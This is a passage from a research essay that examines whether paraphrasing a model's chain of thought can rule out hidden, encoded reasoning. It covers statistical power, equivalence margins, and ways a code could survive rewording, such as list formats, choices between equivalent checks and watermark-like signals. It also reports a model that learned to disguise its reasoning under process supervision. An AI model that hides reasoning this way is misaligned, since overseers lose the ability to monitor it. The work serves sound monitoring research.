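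Other models do depend on codes. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, a paper from 2025, describes a model that learned to disguise its reasoning while tracking a series of coin flips, after training that penalized some of what it wrote. When the experimenters started its chain with a fixed encoding, regardless of which one was correct, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. There was no similar drop when they started the chain without an encoding, so the model's answers depended on the code. A null result on a Claude model with a different training history couldn't have ruled out this dependence.

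The published tests also cover few models. Anwar and colleagues wrote in 2026 that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to have publicly reported an evaluation meant to rule out encoded reasoning. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no heading for a paraphrase test. In it, Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best models it has tested at controlling what they write in their reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

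### Where the two sides disagree

The disagreement comes down to seven questions:

- What is the smallest fall in accuracy that the experiment could have detected?
- Did the rewording remove the code, or could the code have survived?
- How much hidden information could a reworded chain still carry, and how much would a model need to do something that matters?
- Does the hidden work pass through the text at all, or does it happen in the model's activations?
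- Did the questions depend on written reasoning enough for accuracy to fall?
- Would the same test find a code that the experimenter knew was there?
- Does a null result on one model carry over to models trained under stronger pressure to shorten or disguise their reasoning?

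## How small an effect the test could have detected

A model that answers the same questions twice rarely gets the same number right, even if nothing about its reasoning has changed. Any loss from rewording has to be large enough to distinguish from this chance variation. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a real effect of a given size. If power is low, a null result is likely whether or not the effect exists, so it is weak evidence that there is no effect.

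*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a survey that compares two dialog systems. If 65% of all users prefer system B, a survey of 100 people will find a statistically significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 people will find one only about 30% of the time.

Medical researchers have made this mistake. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile, if it existed. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

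### Standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error of an accuracy is then roughly how far it typically lands from the accuracy that the model would have on the whole pool. For an accuracy p on n independent questions,

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Roger's experiment had 1,500 questions. At 80% accuracy, that many questions gives a standard error of 1.03 percentage points, so his standard error of about 1 point is consistent with an accuracy near 80%.

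A paraphrase test compares two accuracies, each with its own error. If the two conditions use separate sets of questions, the errors are independent and their squares add:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For two accuracies near 80% on 1,500 questions each, the result is 1.46 points.

Experimenters can do better by giving both conditions the same questions, as Roger did. Some questions are easy under either condition and some are hard under either, and a paired analysis keeps this variation in difficulty out of the comparison. Only the questions whose outcome flips affect the difference in accuracy. A question that goes from right to wrong after rewording is a loss, and one that goes from wrong to right is a gain. If f is the share of questions that flip in either direction, then for small differences

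SE of the paired difference ≈ √(f / n)

With 1,500 questions and 10% flips, the standard error is 0.82 points, a little over half the figure for independent conditions.

McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired right-or-wrong results, checks whether losses (answers that go from right to wrong) outnumber gains (answers that go from wrong to right) by more than chance would explain. Suppose there are 86 losses and 65 gains on 1,500 questions. Accuracy falls by 21 questions, or 1.4 points. Dividing 21 by the square root of 151, the total number of losses and gains, gives 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the result is null. With 66 losses and 45 gains, accuracy would still fall by 1.4 points, but the total would be only 111, so the fall would be 1.99 standard errors, just enough to count as significant.

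### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that an experiment would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. Its formula follows from the shape of the normal distribution:

1. A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
2. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one lands above the threshold half the time and below it half the time, so power is only 50%.
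3. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below the mean. To reach 80% power, the true difference must therefore be 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold.
4. The minimum detectable effect is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

An experimenter interested only in falls could use a one-sided test, which reduces the multiplier to 2.49. The figures below are for the more common two-sided test.

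*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, applies the paired version of this formula. It points out that the minimum detectable effect depends on how often the two conditions disagree as well as on the number of questions. A test can detect a smaller difference when the conditions seldom disagree. For this reason, one method's 3.0-point gain in the audit was more informative than another's 3.5-point gain on the same number of questions.

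The table gives the smallest fall, in percentage points, that a test would detect 80% of the time.

| Questions | Independent conditions, 80% accuracy | Paired, 10% flips | Paired, 16% flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 29 | 16 (impossible) | 20 (impossible) |
| 198 | 11 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 1,500 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 7,850 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The second row matches the size of GPQA Diamond, a widely used subset of the GPQA science questions. With one answer per question, a test of that size could easily miss a 4-point loss. Halving the detectable effect requires four times as many questions, so detecting a 1-point loss takes about 7,800 questions if 10% flip, more than the 5,000 in the MATH benchmark.

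The first row is the size of AIME 2025, the competition on which Anthropic compared its two retrained copies for Claude Opus 4.6. The formula gives 16 points for 10% flips, but accuracy can't fall by 16 points if only 10% of the answers change. At that flip rate, no possible effect would reach 80% power. In an exact version of McNemar's test, the smallest significant result is six flips that are all losses, and 30 questions would produce only three flips on average. Even if every flip were a loss, the test would detect the resulting 10-point fall only about 7% of the time. Sampling many answers per problem would raise the power considerably. But Anthropic gives no interval or margin when it cites the result in its risk report as showing that paraphrasing does not hinder the model's mathematics.

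Roger's test was much larger. If the true fall were 1.4 points and 10% of answers flipped, the test would have reached significance about 40% of the time. He said a 5-point fall would make him very concerned. A paired analysis would almost always have detected a fall of that size, and even an analysis that ignored the pairing would have detected it about 93% of the time. His null result is therefore good evidence against a 5-point fall but poor evidence against a 1-point fall.

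An experimenter should calculate power for an effect that would matter, not for the effect the experiment found. Card and colleagues warn against using the observed effect, a practice known as post-hoc power analysis. It adds no information, since a difference that fell short of significance always appears to have had power below about 50%.

A paraphrase test with low power can also badly exaggerate a real fall in accuracy when it detects one. With 198 questions and a 10% flip rate, the measured fall must be at least 4.4 points to be significant. If the true fall is 2 points, every experiment that detects it will report more than twice its real size.

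Several null results can also add up to a clear effect. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving treatment after a heart attack, of which only five were individually significant. Together, the 24 trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but the treatment's value went unrecognized for a long time. Three paraphrase tests that each found a fall of 1.4 points, with a standard error of 0.82, would all count as null. Their average would still be a fall of 1.4 points, but with a standard error of 0.47, which puts it about three standard errors from zero. To combine tests this way, researchers need the size and direction of each gap, not just a statement that two copies performed "very similarly".

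### Losses concentrated in a few questions

Overall accuracy can hide a large loss on a small group of questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a similar case. In a preliminary run testing whether fine-tuning had changed models' behavior, an overall score across seven kinds of behavior did not move, although two of the seven had shifted clearly.

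Suppose that paraphrasing lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on the 300 hardest of 1,500 questions and has no effect on the others. Overall accuracy then drops by 2 points. If 10% of all answers flip, a test on all 1,500 questions detects the drop about 69% of the time. A test on only the 300 hard questions, where 20% of the answers flip, is smaller but detects the drop about 97% of the time, because the effect there is five times as large.

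The experimenter has to choose the hard questions in advance, perhaps by the length of the original chains, because someone who searches through many groups after seeing the results will eventually find one with a large drop by chance. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* warns that even significant results for subsets can be unstable.

### More answers per question

The assumed 10% flip rate may be too low. A model with a 70% chance of solving a problem will get it right on one of two attempts and wrong on the other 42% of the time, even if the model and the wording stay the same. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when each model answers once, the variance of the difference on a question is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy, this is 0.16, equivalent to a 16% flip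 rate. Detecting a 1-point fall would then take about 12,600 questions instead of 7,800.

Wang separates this variation into two parts. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set might have shown a different average effect. An experimenter can reduce prediction noise by averaging several answers to each question, but must add questions to reduce data noise.

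On MATH500, a 500-question subset of MATH, Wang found that data noise was typically less than half as large as prediction noise, measured as standard errors. Suppose it is exactly half in a paraphrase test, and that 10% of single answers flip. Of the total variance of 0.10 per question, prediction noise then accounts for 0.08 and data noise for 0.02. With 1,500 questions, the minimum detectable effect is:

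| Answers per question in each condition | Smallest fall detected 80% of the time |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.3 points |
| 4 | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 1.2 points |
| No limit | 1.0 point |

With four answers to each question, detecting a 1-point fall would also take about 3,100 questions instead of about 7,800, and MATH has enough questions for that. On 30 questions, unlimited answers to each would lower the formula's estimate of the smallest detectable fall from 16 points to about 7, so the test still couldn't detect a loss of a few points.

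In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. (His stated assumptions actually give 12.9 and 6.8, because they imply a variance between questions of 1/12, not the 1/9 he uses.) His starting figure is higher than the 6.3 points in the table above because his two models disagree on about 42% of the questions.

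Miller advises against reducing noise by making the model's sampling less random, because this changes the model's behavior and can increase the variation between questions. In a paraphrase test, it would also change the chains of thought under study.

### Several paraphrases and related questions

The experimenter can also reword each chain several times. One paraphrase may be clumsy or drop a detail, and averaging over several makes the result depend less on any one of them. But five paraphrases of one chain aren't equivalent to five separate questions, because if the model always solves that problem, all five will probably lead to the right answer.

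Kaplan's experiment has the same structure. For each of two behaviors, it uses 30 basic questions worded in six ways, making 180 prompts per behavior. Because answers to the six versions resemble one another, Kaplan treats the question as the independent unit and resamples whole questions when estimating error. If the six versions always produced the same answer, the 180 prompts would contain no more information than 30.

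Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller recalculated standard errors for Anthropic models on existing benchmarks to see how much accounting for clusters changed them. On MGSM, which has 2,500 questions made by translating 250 math problems into several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 points to 1.62. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, it tripled. Ignoring clustering makes a test look more sensitive than it is, so a null result looks more reassuring than it should.

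Partial rewording creates clusters in two further ways. Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 chains for each question and cut each chain after several different sentences. A suitable analysis averages the difference between the original and reworded conditions within each question, then calculates the standard error from those averages. The 100 chains remove most of the prediction noise, but the number of independent observations is still the number of questions.

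### Variation between training runs

The retraining design has a source of error that no analysis of individual questions can measure. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, so two copies of a model trained on exactly the same chains would differ slightly in ability. If those random choices happened to improve the copy trained on reworded chains, they could hide a real loss in ability caused by the rewording.

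The usual standard error assumes that chance affects each question independently. As Wang points out, this is true when a model samples new answers but not when it is retrained, because one training run can make the model a little better or worse at many questions at once. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their random training choices. On one benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than expected by chance, and on another, fewer did. The problem is therefore real on some tasks and negligible on others, so experimenters have to measure it on the task they are using.

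Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. This adds a standard error of √2, or 1.41 points, to the difference between two copies. Combined with the 0.82 points from a paired test on 1,500 questions, the total standard error is √(1.41² + 0.82²), or 1.63 points. The minimum detectable effect rises from 2.3 points to 4.6, and would still be 4.0 with unlimited questions.

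More training runs do help. With five copies per condition, the contribution from training shrinks to 0.63 points and the minimum detectable effect falls to about 2.9, or somewhat more after allowing for the small number of runs. This requires ten training runs rather than two, which may explain why experimenters are tempted to add questions instead.

A first step that takes less compute is what Kaplan calls a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model to see how much they differ when there should be no difference. For the retraining design, the experimenter would train two copies on the same original chains. If they differed by 2 points, a 1-point gap between original and reworded training could easily be noise. One such pair gives only a rough idea of the variation, but it would show if training noise was much larger than question-level error.

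Roger's other comparisons are some evidence that random variation between training runs doesn't regularly move accuracy by several points. He found little difference between original and reworded chains with each of four weaker base models. Tests that reword a model's reasoning without retraining the model avoid this source of variation, because they use the same model in both conditions.

### Showing that any loss is small

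Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends a formal procedure for showing that an effect is small and not merely undetected. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and then tests whether the data rule out effects as large as the margin. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the effect is small, so a small, noisy experiment tends to be inconclusive. In an ordinary significance test, the same experiment tends to produce a null result, which can look reassuring.

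Lakens runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise as large as the margin and the other to rule out a fall that large. With each test at the 5% level, both are ruled out if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two margins. The examples below use a margin of 3 points and a 95% interval, which is slightly stricter, and count falls in accuracy as positive.

| Fall found | 95% interval | Fall detected? | Shown to be under 3 points? |
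| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −1.1 to 2.1 | No | Yes |
| 1.5 | −2.4 to 5.4 | No | No |
| 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 5.0 | 3.4 to 6.6 | Yes | No |

The first and third results support the claim that rewording does little harm, even though the third showed a loss. The second result is null, like the first, but does not support the claim.

For claims about encoded reasoning, the experimenter mainly needs to rule out a large fall, so a single upper margin is enough. A large rise also deserves attention because it suggests that the paraphraser corrected mistakes or added help.

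The experiment also needs enough questions to have a good chance of passing. If rewording truly has no effect, a margin of 2.8 standard errors gives an 80% chance that the upper end of the 95% interval will be below the margin. The multiplier is the same as before, so ruling out a 1-point fall takes about as many questions as detecting one. If rewording truly causes a 1-point fall, perhaps through ordinary damage to the text, the margin has to be 1 point wider to give the same chance of passing.

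### Choosing the margin

Lakens recommends fixing the margin in advance, because an experimenter who has seen the data can always pick one just beyond the end of the interval. He prefers margins that follow from a theory or from costs and benefits. Drug regulators, for example, often set fixed limits on how much two medicines may differ. When researchers have neither basis, he suggests the smallest effect they have the resources to detect reliably.

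That last option makes a study's limits clear, but it is poorly suited to a safety claim. A laboratory with 198 questions could adopt a margin of 6 points because it can't test a smaller one. Its result would then rule out losses above 6 points but give no reason to think that a 5-point loss is harmless.

A share of the CoT uplift is a better starting point, because it relates the loss to what written reasoning contributes. Anwar and colleagues use a similar ratio to measure hidden information. They take how much a text helps an agent that knows the code, subtract how much it helps a similarly capable agent that doesn't, and divide the difference by the first agent's benefit. A result of 0 means knowing the code gives no advantage, and 1 means all of the benefit depends on knowing it. The equivalent in a paraphrase test is the fall in accuracy divided by the CoT uplift.

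Suppose an experimenter wants to show that encoded reasoning supplies less than 5 points (10%) of a 50-point uplift. If the paraphraser would destroy the whole code, the margin for the observed fall is 5 points, and about 310 questions are enough at a 10% flip rate. If it would destroy only a fifth of the code, a 5-point contribution would produce a fall of only 1 point, so the margin has to be 1 point and the experiment needs about 7,800 questions.

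The size of the uplift matters just as much. If written reasoning adds only 3 points, 10% of the uplift is 0.3 points, and even with a perfect paraphraser the test needs about 87,000 questions to detect an effect that small. The experimenter also has to estimate the uplift from data. An error of 1 point is 2% of a 50-point uplift but a third of a 3-point uplift, so it distorts the ratio much more when the uplift is small.

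The choice of 10% is still a judgment. A short hidden step that matters might require much less than a tenth of the model's uplift. A margin in accuracy can bound how much encoded reasoning helps on the tested questions, but it can't by itself determine how much risk is acceptable.

### Roger's bound with sampling error

Roger's limit of about 7 points on the contribution of encoded reasoning (E) divides the observed gap (g) by the share of the code that rewording breaks (b). It leaves out the possibility that the true gap is larger than the observed one. A more cautious version uses the upper end of the 95% interval:

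Upper limit on E = (g + 1.96 × SE) / b

The table uses a gap of 1.4 points and several possible standard errors.

| What the standard error includes | SE | Upper limit on the gap | Upper limit on E if b = 50% | Upper limit on E if b = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (Roger's version) | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Paired questions, 10% flips | 0.82 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 15 |
| Paired questions, 16% flips | 1.03 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 17 |
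| Independent conditions | 1.46 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Paired questions, 10% flips, and variation between training runs | 1.63 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 23 |

Sampling error at least doubles the limit. With b at 20%, encoded reasoning could supply at most 15 to 23 points of a 50-point uplift, depending on the row of the table. That is roughly 30% to 46%, compared with the seventh that Roger's figure implies. The result still counts against the hypothesis he most wanted to test, that most of the reasoning is encoded, because every upper limit in the table is below half of the uplift. Every upper limit on the gap is also below the 5 points that he said would worry him. But the margin is narrow, because the limit in the last row passes 25 points, half of the uplift, once b drops below about 18%.

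Only some of these inputs come from the experiment. Roger reported the 1,500 questions, the standard error of about 1 point for each accuracy, and the uplift of more than 50 points. The flip rates are assumptions, but anyone with the question-by-question results could replace them with the real rates. The 1-point variation between training runs is also an assumption, and measuring it would require more training. The 1.4-point gap, Roger's judgment of b, and the assumption of proportional damage all carry over from his original bound.

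The last two columns are not true 95% limits, because the 1.96 accounts for sampling error in the gap but the calculation treats b as exactly known. If the true value of b is 10% instead of 20%, all the limits in the last column double, however many questions the experimenter asked.

At b = 20%, a larger experiment would lower the limit, but not below 7 points unless the gap were also smaller. With 10,000 paired questions and the same gap and flip rate, the limit would fall from 15 points to about 10, ignoring variation between training runs. If the larger experiment found no gap, the limit would be about 3 points.

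Improving the paraphraser can help more than adding questions, because the number of questions needed to establish a given limit on E is inversely proportional to the square of b. Showing that encoded reasoning supplies less than 5 points takes about 7,800 questions with a paraphraser that destroys 20% of a code (b = 20%), but about 2,000 with one that destroys 40%.

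## Whether the rewording removed the code

Roger's bound depends heavily on *b*, the share of a code that rewording breaks, and he estimated *b* by reading examples. Reading can mislead, because a chain can look thoroughly rewritten and still carry all the same information. The code survives if a model, perhaps one that has learned a new convention, can still recover the stored information from the new text.

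### What a paraphrase does to a hidden bit

Take again the model that writes a bulleted list when some quantity is even and a numbered list when it is odd. A paraphraser can treat those lists in three ways:

- **One-to-one.** It turns every bulleted list into a list with dashes and every numbered list into a lettered one. No list looks the way it did, but dashes now mean even and letters mean odd. The code survives in full.
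- **Standardizing.** It turns every list into a bulleted list. The format is the same for even and odd quantities, so the bit is gone.
- **Randomizing.** It tosses a coin for each list. Some lists end up in their original format, but nobody can tell which ones.

Real paraphrasers mix these behaviors. Suppose one keeps the original format 60% of the time and chooses the format by coin toss the other 40%. The table assumes that even and odd quantities are equally common.

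| Paraphraser | Format if even | Format if odd | Best guess at the parity is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-to-one | Dashes | Letters | 100% |
| Standardizing | Bullets | Bullets | 50% |
| Randomizing | Bullets or numbers, equally often | Bullets or numbers, equally often | 50% |
| Mixed | Bullets 80% of the time | Bullets 20% of the time | 80% |

Repeating the code can undo partial randomizing. If the model stores the same parity in five lists and the mixed paraphraser treats each list independently, a majority vote over the five is right 94% of the time. Standardizing avoids this problem because five identical lists reveal no more than one. But a standardizing rule erases only the feature it covers, so a rule about lists won't remove a code in capital letters.

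### Relearning a translated code

A one-to-one paraphrase is a much bigger problem for the retraining design than for tests that reword a model's own reasoning. In those tests, the model still interprets the reworded chain by its old convention. It may be unable to interpret dashes and letters, and if the paraphraser swapped bullets and numbers, it would mistake every odd parity for even and every even one for odd. Accuracy should fall, even though the information is still in the text.

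In the retraining design, the new model has no old code to unlearn, so it can learn the translated code just as the other copy learns the original. A commenter raised this possibility with Roger.

Models pick up habits of this kind from training text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of the same base model, one on responses written by Llama and the other on responses written by Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies' outputs apart 98.9% of the time. This shows only that the patterns survive retraining, not that a model would use them in its reasoning, which is harder than copying a style.

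Roger's two precautions, standardization rules and sampling at temperature 1, address this problem. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At temperature 0 the paraphraser always picks the most probable next token, so a given passage always gets the same rewording, and a new model can learn that mapping. At temperature 1 it picks each token with the probability it assigns to that token. Roger stressed that each individual choice has to be random, because the new model could still learn a mapping that was chosen at random once and then applied everywhere.

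Sampling at temperature 1 randomizes a choice only when the paraphraser gives substantial probability to more than one option. If it has a 95% probability of keeping a list's format, the parity survives almost intact. The standardization rules have to remove the code from features like this.

Rewording a chain several times may do little more to remove a code than rewording it once. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, each for 15 rounds. The wording soon began to alternate between two forms, so each version resembled the one from two rounds before. One sentence, for example, kept switching between calling the Senate filibuster a safeguard and a protection. Predicting the previous version from the new one was hard at first, but after a few rounds it was nearly as easy as predicting the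 next version from the current one, so the later paraphrases had become close to one-to-one.

The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues raised the temperature, rotated among four prompts, or rotated among four models from three developers, which is a reason to doubt that randomness alone is enough. However, their standard procedure kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round, which favors repetition. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning, which supports Roger's decision to sample. They also started from human writing, whereas a chain of thought is written by a model, so even its first paraphrase might be easier to reverse.

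### What a faithful paraphrase has to keep

Content-level codes are harder to remove because the paraphraser is instructed to preserve content. In the television problem, a model could encode information in its choice between two ways of checking that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. It could imagine 1,000 people, of whom 300 own a television and 72 own at least four, or it could divide 7.2% by 30% and confirm that the result is 24%. Both checks are sound, and neither would look odd to a reader.

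A model could store the same bit that the list format stored by using the imagined population as its check when a hidden quantity was even and the division when it was odd. A faithful paraphraser would keep the bit, because swapping one check for the other would change the reasoning. It would also keep any information stored in the order of the two percentages or in the size of the imagined population, which could just as well be 500.

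One of Roger's published examples shows how much of this a paraphrase preserves. The problem gives three corners of a rectangle and asks for the fourth. The original chain subtracts the corners in pairs. Both reworded versions change the layout and the surrounding remarks but keep the same three subtractions in the same order, with the same labels for the corners. Nothing suggests that the order encoded anything in this case, but if it had, both paraphrases would have kept the code.

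Roger and Greenblatt describe a further difficulty. They want a paraphraser too weak to read the hidden information and pass it on, but a weak paraphraser also has trouble rewriting what a stronger model wrote. They divide its failures into two groups:

- **It can't write an alternative.** A strong model may illustrate an abstract idea with a particular example, and the choice of example could carry information. The paraphraser may suspect this and still be unable to think of another example that works. A large prime number in a cryptographic program is a more extreme case, since the paraphraser would have to generate a new prime.
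- **It doesn't understand the text well enough.** The order of two function calls in a program could carry a bit. Swapping them would remove it, but could also break the program, and a paraphraser that doesn't know the rest of the code can't tell whether the swap is safe. An unfamiliar acronym raises a similar problem, because it could be a real term or an invented string holding a message.

One proposal is to penalize a model for writing text that is hard to paraphrase. A developer could require the model to use the standard example of a phenomenon (such as the first one in its Wikipedia article), primes from a common cryptographic library, or a coding style that leaves few choices. These measures change how a model learns to write, so they are more useful to a developer trying to prevent codes than to an experimenter testing existing chains.

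Roger and Greenblatt also tried giving the paraphraser the question and telling it to keep only what was relevant to the answer. This can remove incidental content that an ordinary paraphrase would keep, but it brings back the risk that the paraphraser will solve the problem itself. When GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded GPT-4's solutions to math problems this way, the results kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over solutions that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote unaided, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was doing more than answering from scratch. But the comparison used another model's judgment of quality and ignored whether the final answers were correct, so it can't show whether the paraphraser fixed mistakes. Filtering for relevance would also keep the check in the television problem, because the check is relevant.

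A May 2026 study found that patterns in the steps of a chain survived ordinary paraphrasing better than keywords did.

Some misleading reasoning contains no code for a paraphraser to remove. The biased model described earlier is an example, because its bias comes from its training and the prompt, not from the chain. The commenter who raised this case thought a model could easily learn such behavior, because people often write down reasons other than their real ones. To expose the bias, an experimenter has to change the prompt, for example by removing whatever triggers the bias, and see whether the conclusion changes.

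### Evidence from watermarks

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output so that a detector can recognize it later. People can paraphrase machine-written text to disguise it, so watermark designers routinely test how well the pattern survives rewording.

In the best-known type of watermark, a secret key and the preceding token select part of the vocabulary, called the green list, at each position. The model then favors green tokens. A detector with the key counts the green tokens and checks whether there are more than chance would produce.

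Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues tested this type of watermark in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), using a green list of a quarter of the vocabulary. They had GPT-3.5 and a specialized paraphrasing model reword the text. They measured detection by the chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, where 50% is guessing. After rewording, this chance was above 85% for texts of about 200 tokens and above 90% for texts that were originally about 600 tokens long. They also paid 14 graduate students to remove the watermark by hand, with prizes for the best. The students did better than the models, but the detector still recognized their versions after about 800 tokens on average, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

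The signal survives because paraphrases reuse short sequences of words from the original. A slight excess of green tokens is enough if the text is long. Write γ for the green share expected by chance and ε for the relative excess, so that the real share is γ(1 + ε). The number of tokens needed to reach a score of z standard errors is

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

With γ at 25% and z at 4, the detector needs 48 tokens to flag a text that is 50% green. If paraphrasing reduces the green share to 30%, the detector needs 1,200 tokens, and at 27.5% it needs 4,800. Reasoning models often write chains longer than that.

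A signal carried by a text's meaning survives paraphrasing better than one carried by its wording. In *SemStamp*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) divided the space of possible sentence meanings into regions and had a model regenerate each sentence until its meaning fell in a permitted region. They then had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the text, choosing versions that shared as few word pairs as possible with the original. On passages from a collection of book summaries, using a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of human texts, they still detected 47.4% of the texts marked by meaning but only 4.4% of those marked with a green list. The green-list signal had almost disappeared, since 4.4% is not far above the false-alarm rate.

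In *SAMark*, Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. GPT-4.1-mini reworded the text under two prompts, a plain request to rewrite it and a request to avoid the original's words and phrases. The table gives the share of marked texts detected, again at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Watermark | Carried by | Original text | Plain rewrite | Rewrite avoiding the original's words |
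| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green list | Tokens | 100% | 64.0% | 34.4% |
| SynthID | Tokens | 99.8% | 23.8% | 10.4% |
| SemStamp | Sentence meaning and order | 96.0% | 49.8% | 39.8% |
| SAMark | Sentence meaning only | 98.0% | 90.5% | 88.1% |

Telling the paraphraser to avoid the original's words nearly halved detection of the green list but barely affected detection of SAMark. On web text, plain rewriting lowered detection of SAMark more, from 94.5% to 78.6%, but the instruction to avoid the original's words lowered it by only another 1.8 points.

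Rewording can remove a code even when the code is carried by meaning, as SemStamp's results show. SemStamp's permitted regions depend on the previous sentence, so reordering sentences disrupts the signal. *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting and merging sentences also weakens such methods. Newer designs remove these dependencies one by one. *SemField* (October 2026) proves that reordering intact sentences leaves its signal exactly unchanged.

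*SemTrace* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested the closest parallel to a content-level code. A model reviewing a research paper chose which of two true facts to mention, and these choices carried a mark. Each review contained 12 such choices. On average, a separate model could read about 10.8 of them before paraphrasing and between 9 and 10.6 afterwards, depending on the papers and the paraphrasing prompt. At least 98% of its readings after paraphrasing were correct, so rewording had removed little of the mark. The reviews followed a fixed layout with a set place for each fact, which made the choices easier to read than they would be in an ordinary chain of thought.

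These results make it doubtful that paraphrasing removes every trace of a surface code, and unlikely that it removes much of a content-level one. They don't show that what survives would be useful for reasoning. A watermark detector can use a whole text to answer one yes-or-no question, whereas a model reasoning in code needs specific values at specific steps, probably many of them. A signal that takes 1,200 tokens to recover would be little help, which fits Roger and Greenblatt's estimate that paraphrasing left only about 3 bits per kilobyte of text for the codes they built.

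Meaning-based watermarks were also designed to survive paraphrasing. A code that emerged in ordinary training would have been under no pressure to survive it, unless the training included a paraphraser. But a watermark has to work on any text, while a model's code could specialize in one kind, as Roger and Greenblatt point out. For instance, a code that worked only in algebra solutions could use choices that no general watermark uses.

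### Ways to check removal

The simplest check is to measure how much wording the two versions share. Hou and colleagues count shared bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens). They also use the count to choose among candidate paraphrases. They discard candidates whose similarity in meaning to the original falls too far below that of the paraphraser's first choice, then take the one with the least overlap. An experimenter could do the same. For mathematics, it makes sense to count overlap in the equations separately from overlap in the prose, because the equations have to stay much the same.

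High overlap is a clear warning that a surface code may have survived, but low overlap is much weaker evidence that it was removed, because a one-to-one paraphrase can change every word without losing any information. Translation is an extreme case. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate the responses of five chat models into Chinese, and a classifier could still tell which model wrote the original 91.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

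Their classifier is itself a better kind of check:

| Text given to the classifier | Correct model identified |
| --- | --- |
| Original responses | 97.8% |
| Paraphrases | 91.4% |
| Chinese translations | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Formatting only, with the words masked | 73.1% |

Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each type of text, so it could learn whatever form the original habits of wording had taken. A paraphrase check also needs a classifier trained on the paraphrases, because one trained only on the originals would miss a translated code, as a human reader would. Sun and colleagues attribute the high accuracy on paraphrases to differences in meaning. Some of it could also come from habits of wording that GPT-4o mini translated consistently, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

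For a paraphrase test, the experimenter would label each original chain with features that might carry a code, such as its list format, its first connecting word, or the order of two interchangeable steps. A classifier would then try to recover each label from the reworded chain, on problems it had not seen in training. It needs a baseline that uses only the question, because some kinds of problem may favor bulleted lists whatever the model is hiding. If A is the classifier's accuracy with each input, then

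Share removed = 1 − (A_reworded − A_question) / (A_original − A_question)

Suppose the classifier identifies the list format 60% of the time from the question alone and 100% of the time from the original chain. If its accuracy is 68% on the reworded chain, rewording has removed 80% of the advantage the original text gave it. If its accuracy is 92%, rewording has removed only 20%, the figure Roger assumed for *b*. The classifier's loss isn't the same as the model's loss of a code, since a model may depend on some features more than others, but researchers can measure it and others can repeat the measurement.

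This check covers only the features on the list. To look for others, an experimenter could adapt Wang and colleagues' measure and test how well a model can reconstruct the original wording from the paraphrase. If the paraphrase helps much more than a plain outline of the same steps, it still holds information about the wording. A failure to recover that information is also a null result and needs the same caution, because a weak classifier or reconstruction model can miss information that is there.

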